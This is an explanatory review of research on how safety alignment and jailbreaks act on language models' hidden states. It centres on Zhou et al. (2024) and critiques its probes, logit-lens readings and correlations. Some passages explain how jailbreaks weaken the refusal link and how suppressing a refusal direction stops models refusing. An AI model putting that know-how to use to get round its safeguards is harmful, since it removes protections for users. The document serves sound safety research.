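# How safety alignment and jailbreaks act on a language model's hidden states: the account of Zhou et al. (2024)

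## The three-stage account and the tools behind it

Large language models such as ChatGPT usually refuse requests that their developers consider harmful. Developers train them to do this through safety alignment, a phase that comes after a model has learned to predict text. But a jailbreak, which rewords a harmful request or adds text to it, can get the same model to comply. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied both refusals and jailbreaks by examining the numbers that a model computes on the way from prompt to answer. They proposed a three-stage account: a model learns to recognise harmful requests while it learns to predict text, safety alignment links that recognition to refusal, and jailbreaks break the link.

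Zhou and five co-authors worked at Alibaba Group, the Chinese technology company, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in June 2024 and published it that November in the Findings of EMNLP 2024, a companion volume to one of the main conferences on language processing.

### From a prompt to a hidden state

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its list of numbers after that layer. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each hidden state contains 1,600 numbers.

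Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer's layers work by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, write out the steps. If h stands for the hidden states that enter a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

For each token, the attention step (Attn) takes a weighted mixture of information from other tokens and adds it to that token's hidden state. The MLP is a small neural network that processes each token's hidden state separately and adds its result to that state. A hidden state halfway up the stack is therefore the original list of numbers plus everything the layers so far have added.

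In models of this type, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token can draw on the whole prompt. The model also starts its answer from this token. After the final layer, an output layer turns the last token's hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function converts the scores into probabilities, and the model uses these to pick the next token. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep only the last token's hidden state at each layer. This also lets them compare prompts of different lengths, but it misses anything the model stores only at earlier tokens.

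Which token comes last depends on the prompt format. Chat models use a template that wraps the user's message and ends with header tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Those tokens seem to be a good place to look for signs of harmful content. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted header tokens partway through a model's answer and found that their hidden states gave a much clearer signal of harmful content than the last token of the answer. A line break worked far less well. This matters a little for the 2024 paper because base models have no chat template, and in one comparison the base model's prompts ended with a line break. If the later finding also holds for prompts, the base model was at a disadvantage in that comparison.

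### Base models, aligned models and jailbreaks

A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question by repeating it or inventing more questions, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. Developers turn it into an aligned model in up to two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns which answers people prefer, and developers then adjust the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

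Not every aligned model goes through both fine-tuning and RLHF. Lin and colleagues list Llama-2-Chat as trained with RLHF, but Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct as trained with fine-tuning alone. Zhou and colleagues' sample includes all three, so "aligned" covers models with rather different amounts of safety training.

Refusals are formulaic. In the examples that Zhou et al. print, models from several families open with a stock apology or a statement that they cannot help, then repeat the request, and sometimes explain the objection. The opening affects what follows because a model generates one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. An apology therefore tends to lead to a refusal, and "Sure" to a helpful answer.

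People write some jailbreaks by hand, and search algorithms produce others. Trained refusals are no longer the only defence against them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring so that one failure does less damage. The three-stage account covers only the safeguards that training builds into the model.

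### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states to test what information they carry, without changing the model. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. A researcher runs sentences through the model, saves the hidden state for each word, and labels each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. The researcher then trains a probe to predict the label from the hidden state. If the probe does well on new words, the hidden states contain information about parts of speech, although nobody trained the model to identify them.

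Zhou and colleagues use two probes, which they call "weak classifiers". One is a linear support vector machine, which looks for a flat boundary between two groups of hidden states. The other is a small neural network with a single layer of 100 neurons. They train a new copy of each at every layer of the language model to tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones. They call the procedure Weak-to-Strong Explanation, which reflects the reasoning that if a classifier this weak can separate the prompts, the strong model must already have mostly separated them in its hidden states.

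That reasoning has gaps, which researchers had described well before 2024. A probe can memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, proposed checking for this by training the same probe on random labels and subtracting that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. Linear probes tend to pass this check and more complex ones often do not, which would make the support vector machine the safer of the two. But the check suits properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that applying it to whole sentences is less straightforward, let alone to the harmfulness of a request. Probes also extract a surprising amount of information from networks with random weights, so a high accuracy means little without a baseline.

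A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property of interest. For example, Barez and colleagues mention that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may be detecting word frequency. Even when the hidden states do contain the information, later layers may not use it. To test this, a researcher has to remove or change the information and see whether the output changes, which is the idea behind *Amnesic Probing* (2020).

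### The logit lens

The logit lens reads hidden states as words. Normally the output layer receives only the hidden state from the final layer. The logit lens gives it one from a middle layer instead:

scores = W · h

Here h is the middle layer's hidden state and W is the table of numbers that makes up the output layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe this as setting the contribution of the remaining layers to zero. The method can work because each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so a middle layer's state is often in roughly the same format as the output layer's usual input.

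Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model processing the letters A B C A B, where the obvious next letter is C. The logit lens might first show C among the top 20 candidates at layer 6, then show it rising layer by layer until it ranks first at the end. This lets a researcher see roughly at which layers a prediction forms.

The logit lens is only approximate, because hidden states do not always keep the output layer's format. Belrose and colleagues found that it worked poorly on several model families, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top candidate in more than half the layers was often the input token. It also systematically favoured some tokens over others. On one GPT-Neo model, this bias was 4 or 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final outputs of two other models of very different sizes differed by less than 0.01 bits on the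 same measure. Their tuned lens addresses these problems by learning a correction for each layer.

Zhou and colleagues cite the tuned lens but use the plain one. Belrose and colleagues report no failures of the plain lens on the model families Zhou and colleagues study, although the tuned lens did substantially better on fine-tuned models such as Vicuna. Comparing harmful and ordinary prompts at the same layer offers some protection against the bias, since a general preference for certain tokens should show up in both. The comparison does not remove a limit that the lens shares with probes, which is that later layers may or may not use what a researcher can recover from the hidden state.

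### A small change with a large effect

The three-stage account addresses a puzzle that comes from two 2023 papers. One is *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different team from Zhou et al. (2024). They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on only 1,000 examples, 13 of which dealt with harmful or hostile requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The team proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style or format to use with people.

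Lin and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 queries, then checked how highly the corresponding base model ranked each token at that point in the answer. For Llama-2, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Across three pairs of models, only 5 to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. These were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Here", and refusal words, such as "cannot" and "sorry".

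Zhou and colleagues call it perplexing that such a slight change can make a model harmless. This is partly explained by how Lin and colleagues counted the changes. At each step their base model saw the aligned model's answer so far, and after an opening like "I cannot" even a base model will probably continue refusing. A few changed tokens at the start can therefore decide the whole answer, and the differences were largest near the start. Qi and colleagues developed this point for safety training in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), using base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and of Google's Gemma. This shallowness is typical of standard training but not inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th positions of a response.

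Whether alignment as a whole is "superficial" is still disputed. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that people talk past each other because the hypothesis uses loosely defined terms, such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure the superficial part and found that it accounts for much of alignment, but not all of it. The share was largest for safety and for avoiding toxic language, so the hypothesis fits safety best. These findings don't explain what happens inside a model that makes it start its response with "Sorry" for one prompt and "Sure" for another.

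### The answer in three stages

The first stage in Zhou and colleagues' account is recognition. They say a model learns "ethical concepts" in pretraining, and its early layers give harmful and ordinary prompts different hidden states. Their evidence is that the probes separate the two groups about as well in base models as in aligned ones.

The second stage is association, which Zhou et al. attribute to safety training. In the middle layers, around layers 16 to 24 of the 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat, the logit lens begins to show tokens with what the paper calls positive or negative "emotion". Positive tokens, such as "Sure" and "glad", usually open a compliant answer, and negative tokens, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", usually open a refusal. Neutral tokens, such as "I", can open either. These labels describe where the answer is heading, not feelings, so a model that is about to comply with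 a harmful request counts as positive. The later layers then refine this leaning into the first words of the reply. The base models showed no such leaning.

On this account, jailbreaks act on the association. The early layers still distinguish a jailbroken request from an ordinary one, but the middle layers no longer turn that difference into a clear leaning towards refusal. The paper's evidence includes readings from both tools and an experiment that overwrites a middle-layer hidden state, its only direct intervention on a model's computation.

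If this account is right, the puzzle mostly goes away, because safety training does not have to teach a model what harm is. It only has to connect the distinction the model already makes between harmful and harmless requests to a few opening words, and the rest of the answer follows from those words. Zhou et al. conclude that safety training should aim to strengthen this connection in the middle layers.

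### The models and the prompts

The experiments cover five families of models with openly available weights, because the method requires access to hidden states, which only the developer has for a closed model. The families are Llama-2 and Llama-3 from Meta, Mistral, Vicuna (a fine-tuned version of Llama-2) and Falcon, in sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. All the models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than those of late 2026. Later work would have to test whether the account applies to newer models.

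The harmful prompts came from three public collections used to test refusals: AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. The team had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write 250 ordinary prompts each, which averaged about 10 tokens from GPT-4 and 14 from Claude. For the probes, they drew 500 prompts at random and held back 30% for testing. Because the harmful and ordinary prompts came from different sources, they may differ in style and wording as well as in harmfulness, and a probe can use any of those differences to tell them apart.

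## Whether models recognise harmful requests before safety training

Zhou and colleagues base their proposed recognition stage on probes that distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary ones in base models. Later studies confirm this result, but what the probes detect is less clear.

### The Weak-to-Strong Explanation

Zhou and colleagues trained their two probes on the last token's hidden state after every layer, and also on its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token before the first layer. They then tested each probe on the 30% of prompts they had held back.

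At the embedding layer, both probes did little better than guessing. After one layer their accuracy approached 80%, and after a few more it passed 95%. The results were about the same for base models as for aligned ones, so Zhou and colleagues infer that models learn "ethical concepts" in pretraining and apply them in the early layers.

If probes find a difference between harmful and harmless prompts in a model that has had no safety training, safety training can't have caused it. But the result supports a claim about ethical concepts only if the probes are detecting harm rather than some other difference between the prompts, and the paper's appendix gives reason to doubt that they are.

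### The paper's own controls

In the appendix, Zhou and colleagues test whether the probes were overfitting, that is, memorising their training examples. They shuffled 500 harmless prompts and labelled one half 0 and the other half 1. Most probes scored about 50% on held-out prompts. For Mistral and Llama-3 in chat format, the average was 66 to 67%, which the team tentatively attributed to a variant of attention that these models use. A simpler explanation is an uneven test set. Some reported accuracies, such as 69.8%, are impossible with 150 test prompts but possible with 225, which implies 750 prompts in total. If 500 of those had one label and 250 the other, always guessing the more common label would score 67%.

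This control does little to test whether the probes memorised their training prompts, because a probe that had memorised all of them would still score 50% on new prompts with random labels. Memorising was not the main concern anyway, since the original experiment also scored the probes on held-out prompts.

In a second, more revealing control, the team trained probes to tell harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from harmless prompts written by Claude. The two sets covered very similar topics, and the team thought people would find them hard to tell apart. The probes' accuracy still averaged 94 to 97% across layers. Claude's prompts were slightly longer, but Zhou and colleagues could not say whether length explained the high accuracy.

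A probe can therefore reach about 95% even when its inputs don't differ in harmfulness. In the main experiment, the harmful and harmless inputs come from different sources, so a probe that detected only the source would score just as well as one that detected harm.

Zhou et al. also cite the near-chance accuracy at the embedding layer as proof that their probes cannot overfit. This is probably a weak control. A token's embedding contains no information about earlier tokens, and in chat format the last token belongs to the template, so it should be the same for every prompt. If so, the probe received identical input every time and could not have beaten chance on any classification task. Zhou et al. don't state this, but their results are consistent with it. In a version of the experiment that added jailbreaks as a third class, the support vector machine scored exactly 0.313 at the embedding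 layer in all ten models, which would be unlikely for such different models if their embeddings carried any information about the class. A classifier trained on all the words of the prompt would have been a better baseline.

The appendix also contains plots made with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. In most aligned models, harmful and ordinary prompts formed clearly separate groups after eight or nine layers, but in base models they did not separate well. The plots don't contradict the probe results, because a probe can detect differences that t-SNE misses. They suggest that the distinction is less prominent in base models, which equal probe accuracies would not show.

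### Testing on unfamiliar prompts

Out-of-distribution testing, which uses prompts from a different source, can show whether a probe has learned to detect harm or just the quirks of a dataset. Zhou and colleagues tested only on held-out prompts from the collections they had trained on.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained a support vector machine to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the last token's final hidden state. They mostly used aligned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was consistently above 98% on test data from the same distribution as the training data. They then trained probes on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset plus one of two collections of harmful questions, and tested them on two other harmful collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Accuracy fell to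 0.4–43% on AdvBench and 0–31% on HarmBench.

These test sets contained only harmful prompts, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. A score near zero means that the probe had learned a cue that led it to classify harmful prompts as harmless. That cue may have been sentence form, since AdvBench and Alpaca consist largely of commands, whereas the harmful training prompts were mostly questions.

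Three more tests by Wang and colleagues point to surface cues:

- They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, on the same data. In-distribution accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was mostly above 0.95, so the in-distribution task hardly requires a language model.
- They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes flagged 63 to 92% of these as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly passed 83 to 100% of them.
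- They tried the safe prompts from XSTest, which contain alarming words but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40 to 80% of them.

A probe's failure does not show that the model lacks the concept of harmfulness, because the hidden states may contain information the probe didn't learn to use. Every training prompt with the telltale phrasing was harmful, so the probes could rely on that phrasing. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the aligned models whether prompts were harmful, the models were right 96.5 to 100% of the time. But because these models were aligned, their answers don't show what a base model has learned.

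Wang and colleagues included base models in one smaller comparison. Probes on three of them scored about 99% in-distribution but 33 to 47% on AdvBench, where probes on the aligned versions scored 34 to 43%. This supports Zhou and colleagues' observation that probes perform similarly on base and aligned models, but the probes failed to generalise on both.

Another test found a smaller drop in accuracy. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 types of harm in an aligned Llama model. Accuracy averaged about 0.90 on held-out prompts and 0.60 to 0.65 on unfamiliar ones. Some of the words that triggered the probes most strongly were related to harm, but others were ordinary words such as "say", "top" and "stopped".

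Part of the difference between studies comes from how they measure success. A probe gives each prompt a score and classifies it as harmful if the score is above a threshold. Accuracy can fall sharply if the threshold is in the wrong place, even when harmful prompts still tend to score higher than harmless ones. The AUC, or area under the curve, avoids this problem by measuring the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

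The drop looks much smaller on this measure. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight aligned models. At the last token of the request, the AUC was at least 0.998 in-distribution, between 0.83 and 0.96 on prompts from new sources, and between 0.67 and 0.93 when the harmless prompts were written to look harmful. Cao and colleagues attribute part of the near-perfect score to the sources of their prompts. They ruled out length as an explanation because the AUC stayed at 0.999 or above on 202 pairs of prompts with equal word counts. Their training prompts differed from Wang and colleagues', so the difference in measures may not explain the whole gap between the two sets of results. Still, these probes had clearly learned something that carried over to new datasets.

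### Probes trained on base models

Apart from one comparison, all of this concerns aligned models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, by the independent researcher Tsatsos (2026), tests the pretraining claim most directly. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models built from the same base. One was the official chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base on answers from DeepSeek's larger R1 model.

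Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, which pairs 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, so it is hard for a probe to succeed by spotting keywords. He tested each probe only on types of prompt absent from its training data. For comparison, he trained classifiers on the text alone, the best of which used short sequences of characters. He then repeated the test with OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful.

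| Base model | Probe's AUC on XSTest (text alone: 0.728) | Probe's AUC on OR-Bench (text alone: 0.640) | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

On XSTest, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. Since alarming words appear in both the harmful and harmless prompts, this is good evidence that base models encode something relevant beyond vocabulary. On OR-Bench, the margin shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama the uncertainty ranges of the two methods overlapped. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so the problem was limited to harmless prompts that sound harmful.

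A threshold that flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest flagged only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. This poor transfer makes it more likely that misplaced thresholds explain some of Wang and colleagues' very low accuracies.

Probes trained on the base model worked about as well on its successors. Their AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) report a related result for information that aligned models decline to give. Probes trained on the base models sometimes worked on the aligned versions too.

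The hidden states themselves had changed more than these figures suggest. Tsatsos compared the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt in each model, and found that it had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors. To work out what this should do to a probe, suppose that the scores of each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, and let d′ be the distance between the two averages, measured in spreads. Then

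AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the rotation were the only thing that mattered, a transferred probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation that a newly trained probe could achieve, which is 87% for a rotation of 30°. In the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88 to 98%, somewhat more than their angles predict. Part of the rotation was probably into directions that the probe ignores. Even a noticeable loss of separation has little effect on the AUC at this level: starting from 0.9, losing a tenth of d′ costs only about 0.02.

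These results support the idea that aligned models inherit the distinction from their base models, but they don't show that the distinction is ethical. A base model encodes what phrases mean in context, such as that a "Python process" is software, so its hidden states are much more useful to a probe than a list of words. That knowledge could separate most of the safe and harmful prompts in XSTest without any general notion of harm.

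### How the distinction develops in training

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, measured when during training a model's hidden states begin to distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones. Their detector compares a prompt's hidden states, at several layers, with the averages for safe and unsafe prompts. They applied it to copies of the open model OLMo 2 saved at different points in training, and averaged the detector's F1 score over eight datasets. The F1 score combines the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

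The score was 50 after 1 billion tokens of pretraining, 72 after 42 billion, and 80 at the end of pretraining, after about 5 trillion. Most of this increase came in the first 1% of pretraining, which would make sense if much of what the detector uses is fairly basic knowledge of words and topics. The score rose to 90 after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

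That last jump is a problem for the claim that models learn to recognise harm in pretraining "rather than" in alignment. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also compared the base and aligned versions of four models. Base models did adequately on prompts like those in the detector's training set, but lost more accuracy than aligned models on other datasets. An in-distribution test like Zhou and colleagues' would largely miss this difference.

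The phrase "ethical concepts" also suggests something broader than harmful requests. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five concerns of psychology's moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used short scenarios to find a direction for each concern in seven base models and their aligned versions. Then they checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern scored higher along the direction than other posts. This is a stricter test than using held-out scenarios, because Reddit posts look quite different from the scenarios used to find the directions.

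All five concerns were detectable in all seven base models, though often weakly. Yu and colleagues give a lower bound of just 0.55 for the AUC. They also report each result at the layer where the separation was greatest, which tends to make weak effects look stronger. Later training strengthened care in Llama-3.1-8B but weakened all five concerns in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that this training rewires moral structure that already exists.

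Unlike the probe studies, the study by Yu and colleagues also intervened on the models. They added each direction to the hidden states while a model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted steadily as the intervention got stronger. So at least some of the moral information in base models can influence what they say, although answering a questionnaire is very different from refusing a request.

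### What survives of the first claim

Good evidence supports the modest version of the claim, that a model's hidden states already separate many harmful requests from harmless ones before any safety training, and do so better than the words alone. Safety training can therefore build on this separation, but how much it adds is uncertain. Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between base and aligned models on unfamiliar prompts, while Chrabąszcz and colleagues found a gain of ten points.

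The claim about early layers is weaker, because it rests on the experiment in which source and harmfulness coincide. Wang and colleagues' probes on first-layer hidden states scored 94 to 98% in-distribution but only 23 to 33% on AdvBench, so high accuracy in an early layer can come entirely from cues that don't generalise. Tsatsos, who controlled for alarming words, typically got the best results from layers between just over halfway and about five sixths of the way through the model. Earlier layers may have worked nearly as well, but his results don't point to them in particular.

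The weakest part of the claim is the term "ethical concepts". Researchers supply the labels when they train a probe, and the probe can combine any features that match them. If a base model separately encodes that one prompt is about weapons, another about fraud and a third about poison, a probe can combine these into "harmful" even if the model has no such category. Shah and colleagues found nearly the same direction for 55 types of harm, which suggests that a model can have a general category. But they tested an aligned model, and all 55 probes used the same small set of harmless prompts for contrast, so the shared direction may partly reflect the source of the prompts. If base models encode only the separate topics, safety training has to form the category of harmful requests as well as link it to refusal.

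## How safety training links recognition to refusal

If a base model already separates many harmful requests from harmless ones, safety training may only need to link that distinction to refusal. Zhou and colleagues looked for this link in the middle layers, using the logit lens and a score derived from it. Later studies tested the link more directly by changing hidden states and observing what the model did.

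### Words in the middle layers

Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-2-7b-chat's hidden states on 500 ordinary prompts. The first few layers gave meaningless tokens, and words such as "Sure" ranked highest only between layers 16 and 24. Harmful prompts showed the same pattern, but with words such as "sorry".

The base version of Llama-2 instead favoured format words such as "answer" and the Italian "quelle" for both kinds of prompt. The base versions of Falcon, Llama-3 and Mistral similarly produced attempts at an answer, meaningless tokens, or list words such as "List" and "Item".

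The team used token lists it compiled by hand to judge "emotion", the paper's name for a leaning towards accepting or refusing. The positive list includes openers such as "Sure". It also includes "1", "step" and "Title" because they often begin a set of instructions, but omits "List" and "Item", which could begin one too. The negative list includes "cannot" and "unfortunately", but also "illegal", "dangerous" and "fake". If "fake" comes up for a request about a fake passport, it may reflect the topic rather than a leaning towards refusal. The team could identify all the English and Chinese tokens but not all those in other languages.

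A bigger problem with the comparison is that the aligned and base models' prompts ended differently. The aligned model's chat template marks the start of an assistant's reply, but the base model's prompts ended with a line break, after which such a reply is only one of many plausible continuations. The absence of "sorry" in the base model may therefore be due to this difference in prompts rather than to a missing link between harm and refusal.

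### Top-K Intermediate Consistency

To put a number on the pattern, Zhou and colleagues defined Top-K Intermediate Consistency. For each prompt, they take the K tokens that the logit lens ranks highest at layer l. They count how many prompts have a given token t among their guesses, and call this f(t). Then they keep the K tokens with the highest counts, a set called T, and compute

C = (1/K) × Σ f(t)/N, summed over the tokens t in T

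where N is the number of prompts. A score of 1 means that every prompt produced the same K guesses.

Suppose that K = 2 and four harmful prompts give these guesses:

- Prompt 1: "sorry", "cannot"
- Prompt 2: "sorry", "unfortunately"
- Prompt 3: "sorry", "cannot"
- Prompt 4: "cannot", "illegal"

"Sorry" and "cannot" each appear for three of the four prompts, so C = ½ × (3/4 + 3/4) = 0.75. The score measures only how much the guesses agree, so replacing "sorry" with "Sure" and "cannot" with "step" throughout would leave it at 0.75, although the model would be leaning towards compliance. If the four prompts produced eight different refusal words, the score would drop to 0.25, even though every guess pointed towards refusal.

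For each of seven aligned models, Zhou and colleagues set K = 5 and averaged the score over eight middle layers. They compared this average with the model's attack success rate on plain harmful requests and on jailbroken versions. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack.

| Model | Mean consistency | Attack success rate, plain requests | Attack success rate, jailbreaks |
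|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.81 | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.66 | 0% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 0.54 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.48 | 7% | 68% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.41 | 39% | 73% |
| Vicuna-13b | 0.36 | 5% | 48% |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.25 | 11% | 65% |

The paper prints the three values for Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.2 in the wrong order, and the row here corrects them. In that order, the model would answer 48% of plain harmful requests but only 7% of jailbroken ones. Another table in the paper gives the two rates as 7% and 68%, and 0.48 is the average of the model's eight layer scores.

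The paper reports correlations between consistency and attack success rate of −0.516 for plain requests and −0.810 for jailbreaks. The seven corrected rows give about −0.46 and −0.80. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval for plain requests runs from about −0.90 to +0.44, so the true correlation could be zero or positive. The interval for jailbreaks runs from about −0.97 to −0.11. Both intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the models were independent, and four of the seven come from Llama-2 base models.

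The jailbreak correlation comes entirely from the gap between Meta's three chat models and the other four. It is about 0 among Meta's three and +0.24 among the other four. Meta's models had more consistent guesses and were harder to jailbreak, but they differ from the others in many ways, including their training. A model can also refuse fairly reliably without much consistency. Vicuna-7b had the lowest consistency score of the seven but fully answered only 11% of plain harmful requests, while the more consistent Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.1 fully answered 39%.

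### Refusals in base models

Safety training does not supply the whole link, because base models also refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests, using prompts that marked the user's and assistant's turns. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to something about the harmful ones.

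The post also notes that Qi and colleagues had already found refusals in the base version of Llama-2-7B. Zhou and colleagues saw only format words in the same model, and the earlier refusals make it more likely that the prompt format hid an existing tendency to refuse.

Kissane and colleagues then asked whether base and chat models refuse in the same way. They used the refusal direction, a direction in hidden-state space that tracks whether a model is about to refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had shown in 13 chat models that changing hidden states along one such direction could cause or prevent refusals. In Qwen and Gemma, the chat model's direction also worked in the base model. Adding it raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88%, and suppressing it largely stopped them from refusing.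 For these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

That mechanism may instead have come from ChatGPT's refusals. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 date from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their pretraining data may include web pages containing its refusals, which a base model could learn to imitate. LLaMA 1 is a useful check because its web data is older. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction made LLaMA 1 refuse more, though often by claiming that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Suppressing the direction did not stop its refusals. Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model, which could explain these differences.

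A commenter on the post suspected that companies had given some of these "base" models safety training before release. This led to a test of Pythia 12B, an open model whose public pretraining data predates ChatGPT. It refused 13% of the harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. The rates depend on the prompt, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge, but leaked ChatGPT text can't be the only source of refusals in base models.

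Pretraining could still be an important source of the link, since pretraining text can teach a model to refuse. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested this by adding reflections on safety to the pretraining data. On one jailbreak test, the attack success rate of the resulting base models was 2.9% and 1.0% with two versions of the method, compared with 9.9% without the reflections. How much safety training has to add therefore depends on the base model's pretraining data. Zhou et al.'s claim is too strong if it means that alignment creates the link from nothing, but alignment still plays a large part in making the link reliable, given the rise from 48% to 90%.

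### Separating harmfulness from refusal

None of this shows that a model refuses because it has recognised harm. Aligned models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could track harmfulness, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that models answer and harmless ones they refuse, and by reading hidden states at two different tokens.

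Zhao and colleagues examined the hidden states at two tokens, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template tokens that follow the request. Both hidden states can draw on the entire request. At each position, they located one cluster for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked where the hidden states fell when the model made a mistake, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one.

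At the end of the request, the hidden states of requests that the model handled wrongly tended to be close to those of requests with the same harmfulness. A harmful request was closer to the harmful cluster even if the model went on to answer it. At the end of the prompt, the same request was closer to those that the model answered. The hidden state therefore mainly reflects harmfulness at the first position and the model's coming response at the second.

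Zhou and colleagues looked only at the last token of the prompt, which is where Zhao and colleagues find refusal in aligned models given prompts in chat format. Some of what Zhou and colleagues' probes detected there may therefore have been the coming refusal rather than recognition of harm. Their account also places the step from recognition to refusal between layers, but part of it may happen between tokens, as the template tokens take in information from the request before them.

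Zhao and colleagues next computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. The harmfulness direction runs from the centre of the harmless cluster to the centre of the harmful one. They report that the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

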